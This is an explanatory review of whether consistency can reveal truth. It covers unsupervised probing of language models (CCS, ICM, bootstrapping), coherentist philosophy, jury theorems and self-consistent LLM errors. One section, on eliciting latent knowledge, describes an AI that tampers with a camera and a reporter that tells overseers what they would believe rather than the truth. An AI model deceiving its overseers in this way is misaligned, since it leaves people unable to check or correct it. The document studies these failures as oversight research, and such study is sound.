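Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated humanoid robot. When the data came from the behaviour being evaluated, the direct method had an average squared residual of 1.11 and an average error of 6% of the true value. With data from a much more random version of that behaviour, its residual fell to 0.07 but its error rose to 63%. On the same data, the second method had a residual of 484 but an error of 10%.

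Iterated amplification resembles the second method. The team consults a slowly changing average of recent versions of X, and training changes X's answer to fit the team's. This prevents training from changing X's subanswers just to make them agree with its answer, but it can't supply missing data. In the two-situation example, the second method never trains the second value, so if the model happens to output 100 for it, the first value settles at 99.

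## Can truth be recognised by its consistency alone?

True answers obey rules. A statement and its negation can't both be true, for example, and neither can two different answers to the same sum. This suggests that we could find the truth without an answer key by looking for answers that obey the rules. The method works only if false answers usually break them.

### A rule that many functions obey

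Suppose a program should multiply whole numbers by 7. Multiplication obeys the rule

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y),

so a program that breaks this rule must be faulty. But multiplying by 8 obeys it too, since 8(x + y) = 8x + 8y. The rule implies that f(2) = f(1) + f(1) = 2f(1), that f(3) = 3f(1), and so on. Every value follows from f(1), and the rule leaves f(1) open. Mathematicians call the functions that obey it linear.

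Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this rule into a test. It applies to arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, such as the remainders after division by 101. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the results obey the rule. Let δ be the share of pairs that fail. If δ is below 2/9, some linear function matches the program on at least 1 − 2δ of all inputs. For example, if 1% of pairs fail, the function matches the program on at least 98% of inputs.

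For each x, the proof takes the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y. This expression equals f(x) whenever the pair passes, so the program's answer f(x) can differ from the most common value only if at least half of the pairs containing that x fail. Since only a share δ of all pairs fail, this can happen for at most a share 2δ of the inputs. The longer part of the proof shows that the most common values form a linear function.

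The same vote can repair a program that is occasionally wrong. However, it repairs the program towards the nearest linear function. If a program multiplies by 8 with a few slips, the vote removes the slips and leaves a perfect program for multiplying by 8. One known value, f(1) = 7, would expose the error. (Philosophers make a similar objection to the idea that beliefs are justified just by fitting together.)

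### Searching a model for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth inside language models in this way. A model can produce false text even if it has learned the facts, because it learns to imitate what people write. They therefore ignored its output and studied its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

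1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a contrast pair.
2. Record the model's activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number should be the probability that the text is true.

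The training uses no correct answers. It minimises a loss, a penalty with two terms. If p⁺ is the probe's number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its number for the "No" text, the terms are:

- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, but the confidence term would then add 0.25 per question. Giving both texts 0 makes the confidence term zero but raises the consistency term to 1. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

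Burns and colleagues argued that truth obeys such rules and that little else represented inside a language model would. Over ten datasets and five models, their method, CCS, averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

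Even a CCS probe that separates true statements from false ones perfectly can't identify which group is true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout gives the same loss. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever labelling was more accurate, but they also described a way to tell the groups apart in principle, using statements joined by "and".

### Any labelling can pass

The loss leaves much more open than that swap. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every way of labelling the questions yes or no can reach the best possible loss. Suppose somebody labels three questions by tossing a coin, and a probe follows the coin:

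| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the cat example, the consistency term is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and the confidence term is min(0, 1)² = 0, which gives the wrong answer the lowest possible loss. Either label gives zero loss for any question, so for 1,000 questions all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings have zero loss.

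Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. Given any probe and any labelling, we can replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe disagrees with the labelling. The new probe agrees with the labelling everywhere and has the same loss. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01.

This theorem needs a small correction to the original confidence term, which rewards numbers near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which rewards both equally. In the example, the new term is also 0.01 before and after.

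The theorems show that bad probes with a good loss exist, but not that training finds them or that a formula as simple as the probe can express them. This leaves room for a defence of CCS. Training always has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. If truth is prominent in a model's activations, training might find it even though the loss doesn't require it.

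### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested this defence by adding other prominent features to the text. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They compared the probes with two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts the activations into clusters.

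In the first experiment, the methods had to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, they all did well on Chinchilla. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

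The added word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that reacted only to the word would have a high loss. To get a low loss, it has to react to the combination of word and answer, for example by giving a high number to "positive" after a "Banana" review and to "negative" after a "Shed" review. Such a probe is perfectly consistent about negation but ignores what the review says about the film.

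The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 was less affected, but it showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

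In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, though they were accurate on other topics. This result is weaker than the other two because PCA, k-means and the probes on the instruction-trained T5 mostly gave the right answer for companies.

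The defence therefore holds in some cases, because truth can be the most prominent feature, as it was with the ordinary film prompts. In another "Banana" experiment, on text topics, the correct answer remained more prominent than the added word, and PCA still found it. But prominence decides the outcome, and consistency seems to add little. CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although PCA doesn't use the consistency rule.

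Prominence can also depend on wording that should make no difference. On questions about common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally than when it did not. Someone without an answer key would have no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

Another defence is that only a few features behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing what many different groups believe, including political parties and believers in superstitions. In *Discussion* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a post about the paper, they gave a probability of over 95% that CCS won't directly help align AI, and 70% that consistency-based methods in general won't.

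### What a person would believe

A more sophisticated rule might exclude "Banana" but still allow a complete set of human beliefs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor predicts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. The system then picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

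The predictor's calculations must somehow reflect the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly. Its owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using those calculations. They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label. At least two kinds of reporter would fit this training:

- A **direct translator** converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
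- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The two give different answers only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, so they have the same training loss on examples that people label correctly. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

Checking the answers against each other doesn't show whether they are true. If the diamond has been swapped for a fake, the human simulator still answers that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody has stolen it and that the camera is working. These answers are consistent with each other and with the video. A careful person's beliefs about the vault could be logically consistent and still be false.

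Rewarding properties other than consistency can also fail to select for truth. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a person who sees the same reassuring video always gives the same answers. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to pick among the situations that might have produced the video. Its answers would then vary, and each set would describe a possible situation, but not necessarily the real one.

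Alice looks like a small-scale human simulator, though the experiments don't settle this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than track her beliefs.

### Internal coherence maximization

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method by which Wen and colleagues found labels that predict one another, demands more than negation consistency. They present it as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that too many features satisfy simple logical rules. The score for a set of labels D is

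U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

The model gives a probability for each example's label, based on all the other examples and their labels. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is higher when the labels predict each other well. I(D) counts contradictions, and α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

For example, suppose a model has to label two pairs of claims. The first pair is "lying is less harmful than honesty" and its reverse. The second is "cheating on software tests is less harmful than writing correct code" and its reverse. The logical rule requires exactly one true claim in each pair, so there are four possible labellings. Given the label that honesty is less harmful, the model can predict that writing correct code is too, so the labelling that favours both scores well. A labelling that favours honesty and cheating scores badly because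 neither label helps the model predict the other.

Checking every labelling would take too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
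5. Repeat from step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor labellings that no single change would improve. But the search still often got stuck when Wen and colleagues began with labels for all the examples, either random or from the model's first guesses. It was more robust with only a few initial labels, and even starting with wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy.

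Models fine-tuned on these labels did nearly as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones:

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's) | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using ICM labels instead of human ones. Another Anthropic model judged it to be as good, on average, as an assistant trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

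"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) on a task designed to be impossible. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favoured mentioning the sun. Its labels could be perfectly consistent with one another and still reflect a different preference.

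### Where the supervision comes from

If consistency can't identify the truth, these results need another explanation. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the missing information comes from the model's original training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, adding one answer at a time. (ICM's score is a close relative, in which each answer is predicted from all the others.)

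In their example, a model estimates that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% are split equally among four combinations: mustard or something else on burgers, with ketchup or something else on fries. Asked only about burgers, the model ranks mustard (35%) above mayonnaise (30%). But the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both, at 30%, because each of the other pairs has only 17.5%.

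The most coherent answers are the set to which the model already assigns the highest probability. If a model assigns a higher probability to a false set of answers than to the true one, perfect optimisation will select the false set. Qiu and colleagues prove that their guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produces the correct answers. They stress that this is a worst-case guarantee, and that they haven't shown that coherence beats other methods in practice.

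In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a small model repeatedly answered 100 mathematics problems with its other answers in view. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and it also improved on problems outside the set. However, accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so much of the gain had disappeared by the end, and identifying the best round requires an answer key. Some runs of an earlier version collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suspect that these runs had settled on highly coherent but inaccurate answers, and they reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state.

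### Tests of where it fails

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that much simpler methods came close to ICM's reported results. When the task was to choose the better reply, showing the model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it several with correct labels. High scores on such tasks may therefore show mainly that the model needed little help.

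They also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on the same replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the correct answers couldn't have known when to stop.

Another reason the misconceptions task may have been too easy is that its consistency rule leaked some information about the correct labels. The rule specified which answers share a label. For example, all the answers offered for the biggest European city that isn't a capital are false, so if the model recognised one of them as false, the rule marked the others false too.

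Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM because it needs less compute. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels examples again with those labels in its prompt. Each round replaces the labels A with T(A). They also tested CCS, PCA and probes trained on easier questions with known answers.

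In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, while a character in the prompt agreed with one solution at random. The character's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractions reduce accuracy more.

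Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, with a prompt about whether each statement was true. Almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception combined many PCA directions, but it did not avoid a distracting feature in a similar test on online comments.

Rare failures were also hard to find. The methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the probe trained on easier questions ranked a random pair correctly more than 75% of the time, reaching 87% with the larger of two models. This matters for oversight because dangerous behaviour may be rare, and people who can't recognise it can't balance the training examples. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail without anyone noticing.

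The last test mixed mathematics with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the methods were often about as confident on both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

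## When is agreement evidence of truth?

A set of labels that favours one political side throughout can still be perfectly coherent. Philosophers face the same problem with people's beliefs, which can fit together and still be false. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Many modern coherentists treat coherence as a sign of truth, though most don't hold that it makes beliefs true.

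Coherentism offers a way out of an old regress. If Lucy knows that she will pass tomorrow's exam, she must have reasons, such as how well she has prepared. Those reasons need reasons of their own, and so on without end. In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour replied that a whole system of beliefs is justified by being coherent, and that each belief is justified by belonging to that system rather than by a chain of reasons.

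The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two classic objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to each other, so it gives no reason to think they match the world. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Contrast-consistent search has an extreme form of this problem, since every possible labelling can reach the lowest loss.

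Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations and memories. If these beliefs deserve some trust before anyone checks whether they fit with other beliefs, coherence is no longer the only source of justification. Philosophers came to debate whether this initial trust is necessary using the example of witnesses.

### Can agreement create credibility?

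In a 1946 book, the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence. But a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so the witnesses would be extremely unlikely to agree unless they were telling the truth. Lewis compared this to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a large collection.

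Lewis thought agreement between reports is evidence of truth only if each report has some credibility of its own. The parts of a novel give no reason to believe that it happened, however well they fit together. BonJour disagreed. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they are all habitual liars.

The standard probabilistic version of the dispute favours Lewis. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, credits Michael Huemer with the first proof, in 1997. Let A be the claim that both witnesses make. A report has no credibility if hearing it leaves the probability of A unchanged, which means the witness is equally likely to make the report whether A is true or false.

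Suppose one witness reports A with probability q whether or not A is true, and another does so with probability s. If their reports are independent given whether A is true, the chance that both report A is q × s in either case. Their agreement therefore leaves the probability of A unchanged, as would agreement among a thousand such witnesses.

BonJour's view still seems plausible, and an example in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* helps explain why. Ten suspects, including Smith, are equally likely to be guilty, and each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. A liar names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 50%, and if a second independently names him, it rises to 90%.

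But these witnesses do have some credibility, because they name the culprit half the time, while a random guess would be right only a tenth of the time. A witness would have no credibility if he were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Any number of such witnesses could name Smith, and the probability that he is guilty would stay at 10%.

BonJour was right that agreement among reports can be evidence of truth even when each report is more likely to be false than true. Suppose there are ten suspects, and each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time and otherwise picks an innocent suspect at random. If six witnesses independently name Smith, the probability that he is guilty is about 94%. Roche defends BonJour by arguing that he meant witnesses whose reports are as likely to be true as false. The proof doesn't cover such witnesses when there are ten suspects.

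Poston accepts the proof but denies that we must trust individual reports before noticing that they agree. One night he saw a curious shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom and dismissed it. The next day his son said something like "snake", and a few days later his six-year-old daughter said it too. Neither remark would have meant much alone, since the children often pretended to see animals. After the third clue he searched the room and found a snake.

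The story shows that people may notice evidence only once it fits a pattern. The story is weaker evidence for the claim that agreement can create credibility, because children are presumably at least a little more likely to say "snake" when there is a snake in the room.

### Two witnesses

Suppose two witnesses independently answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. They are both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. So when they agree, the probability that they are right is 49/58, or about 84%.

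If the second witness always copies the first, they always agree and are right 70% of the time, so the second answer adds nothing. If the second copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, an agreed answer is right about 75% of the time. In this example, copying also raises the rate of agreement from 58% of questions to 79%, so frequent agreement can be a reason to trust each agreement less.

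If both witnesses are at chance, an agreed answer is right 50% of the time, as Huemer's proof implies. If each is right only 30% of the time, agreement lowers the chance that their answer is right to 16%.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two independent witnesses each give the right answer 70% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 3% of the time. The chance that both give the same wrong answer is 10 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.9%. They agree on the right answer 49% of the time, so an agreed answer is right about 98% of the time.

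That figure assumes that the witnesses' errors are spread across different wrong answers. If half of each witness's errors fall on one tempting answer, it drops to 95%, and if all of them do, it returns to 84%. The figure for two language models therefore depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes between two options. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above 50%, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large group will almost certainly be close to 70%, which is a majority.

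Voters can fail to be independent even if they don't influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes that act on many voters at once, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and heat or noise in the room. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

For example, suppose three quarters of questions are easy and each voter is right 90% of the time on them. The rest are misleading, and each voter is right only 10% of the time. Overall, each voter is still right 70% of the time. Even if the votes on any given question are independent, the majority does much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts:

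| Number of voters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 75% |

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right on the easy questions but also more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy never rises above 75%, the share of questions that are easy.

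*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a similar limit for juries. If each juror is better than chance at interpreting the shared evidence, a larger jury is more likely to interpret it correctly. But the evidence itself may be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

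Suppose the evidence shared by all jurors points to the correct verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. Then even a unanimous jury of a million people can't justify more than 90% confidence in guilt. If "beyond reasonable doubt" requires 95% confidence, no jury can meet that standard from this evidence.

Samples from one language model resemble these jurors because they share the model's errors, and voting does not remove shared errors.

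Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes shaped by shared influences may be independent once all of those influences are held fixed. But in some cases the fixed influences will be misleading and voters will usually be wrong, so the second assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence.

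Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still more accurate than small groups. The theorem requires easy questions to be at least as common as equally misleading ones. The questions in the table meet this condition because voters are right 90% of the time on easy questions and wrong 90% of the time on misleading ones, and easy questions are more common. If three quarters of the questions were misleading, adding voters would lower accuracy.

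Some correlation is harmless in a large enough group. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) showed that a suitable voting rule converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how much they vary together, becomes small as the group grows. The average covariance can become small if each voter shares influences with only a few others. It doesn't in the table, because every voter finds the same questions misleading.

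### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Most coherent beliefs support each other without being identical. Philosophers have therefore looked for a general measure of coherence, hoping that a more coherent set of reports would always be more likely to be true. This can hold only if other things are equal, since reliable witnesses who tell a slightly disjointed story may deserve more trust than unreliable witnesses who tell a neat one. Two proofs show that no such measure is possible, even when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility.

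Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first proof in a 2003 book. Their 2006 version, *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assumes that the witnesses are equally reliable and that each reports one statement. The coherence measure must depend only on the probabilities of the reported statements and their combinations, and it must be able to rank any two sets of statements.

Let x be how often a witness makes a report when it is false, divided by how often the witness makes it when it is true. Reliability is 1 − x. If a₀ is the prior probability (the probability before anyone hears the reports) that all three statements are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on, the probability that all three are true, given the reports, is

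a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets with the same prior probability of being entirely true:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true (a₀) | 5% | 5% |
| One false (a₁) | 30% | 20% |
| Two false (a₂) | 10% | 70% |
| All three false (a₃) | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given reports with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, given reports with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

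Reliable witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one statement is false. This favours set 2, where a single false statement is less likely. With less reliable witnesses, two false statements also become a serious danger, which favours set 1. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent is less likely to be true at one of the two reliabilities. The problem arises only with three or more statements. Bovens and Hartmann show that a measure can rank pairs with equal prior probability so that the more coherent pair is always more likely to be true.

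Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. Each witness is either completely reliable or guessing, and a guesser makes the claim exactly as often as its prior probability. If h is that prior probability and r is the chance that a witness is reliable, the probability of the claim after both reports is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)).

If r is 10%, agreement between two witnesses raises a claim with a prior probability of 10% to about 33%, and a claim with a prior of 30% to about 45%. If r is 50%, the same claims rise to about 93% and 89%, so the one that started out less likely ends up more likely. Two guessers would rarely agree on the less likely claim, so agreement on it is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Any measure that rates one case as more coherent than the other will therefore match the order of these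 final probabilities at only one of the two values of r.

Olsson's result applies to any measure of coherence that depends only on the content of the reports and scores some cases of full agreement higher than others. Under such a measure, more coherent reports are not always more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. Agreement can still raise the probability of a claim, as it does in every case above.

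Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, offer coherentists five ways to reply:

- They can count the problem cases as equally coherent. For example, one measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. It gives every case of full agreement the same score, so Olsson's proof doesn't apply to it.
- They can hold different things equal, such as the prior probability of each statement rather than of the whole set. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample under this condition but couldn't prove that none exists.
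- They can define a witness's reliability differently, since both proofs depend on particular definitions.
- They can apply coherence to statements themselves rather than to reports. However, Meijs and Douven show that several popular measures then fail even if each statement's prior probability is held equal.
- They can let judgements of coherence help to set probabilities, rather than calculate coherence from probabilities. Whether this leads people towards the truth is then a question about people and the world, which Meijs and Douven leave open.

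The first reply doesn't remove every difficulty. Meijs and Douven compare three unrelated statements, about a brown chair, the charge of electrons and the day of the week, with the statements that a bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. The bird statements are clearly more coherent. But in Bovens and Hartmann's model, with suitable probabilities, the unrelated statements are more likely to be true at some levels of reliability, even though both sets have the same prior probability.

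A coherence measure that doesn't track truth in every case may still track it in most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one for almost all the established measures. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best available guide when more direct evidence is missing.

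## How often do models repeat the same wrong answer?

When a language model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample, the disagreement can serve as a warning, but when it gives the same wrong answer every time, its samples agree just as they would if the answer were right. How well agreement indicates correctness therefore depends on how common these self-consistent errors are. Researchers have measured this in models whose weights stay fixed, so the results don't include any effect of training on the models' own answers.

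### Disagreement as a warning

Majority voting requires answers that a program can match and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Its benefit also varies by task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with PaLM, voting added only 1 to 6 percentage points on commonsense questions, far less than on grade-school mathematics. Weighting responses by the probability the model assigned them didn't help, because right and wrong solutions had similar probabilities.

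Answers in full sentences are harder to count, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by counting meanings:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model judges this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

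The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.61 if seven mean one thing and three mean another, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. A high value means the model may be making up its answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

The usual measure of such a warning is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version that counted wordings instead of meanings.

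Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 15 more answers. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error.

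Requiring all 15 samples to match is a strict test, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would pass only 46% of the time. But the sampling settings favoured likely words, which makes repeats more common.

The table shows AUROC for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on science questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
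| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on correct labels | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on them, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. It can do worse than chance because some correct answers vary from sample to sample, while self-consistent errors hardly vary. The probe did best, but it was trained on examples already labeled right or wrong.

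Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so repeated sampling would miss a larger share of their errors. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and all the models tested are now old, so the trend may not hold for current models.

Tan and colleagues traced some of these errors to common misconceptions. When asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model kept answering aluminium, a mistake found on many websites. The correct answer is magnesium. The researchers couldn't establish how many errors arise this way because they didn't have the full training data.

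### Most errors can be consistent even when consistency is informative

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors a consistency filter would miss. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 up to 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They also altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each alteration. Consistency here mostly means agreement across rewordings, and they counted a set of answers as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

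This produced 23,170 observations:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Inconsistency is a useful warning, because inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. They made up 10% of the observations but accounted for 40% of the errors.

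But the other 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) were consistent. Consistent answers were wrong less often than inconsistent ones (5.8% versus 33.7%), but there were many more of them (20,792 versus 2,378). Keeping only the consistent answers would lower the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across all versions, and that raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 made little difference. Both results follow largely from the scoring method, so they are weaker evidence of persistent errors than they seem. For a multiple-choice question, the consistency score compares four answers, the original and three variants. A single different answer lowers the score to 0.59, so any threshold from 0.6 upwards requires all four to match. The number of identical errors, 942, equals the number of consistent errors on multiple-choice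 questions.

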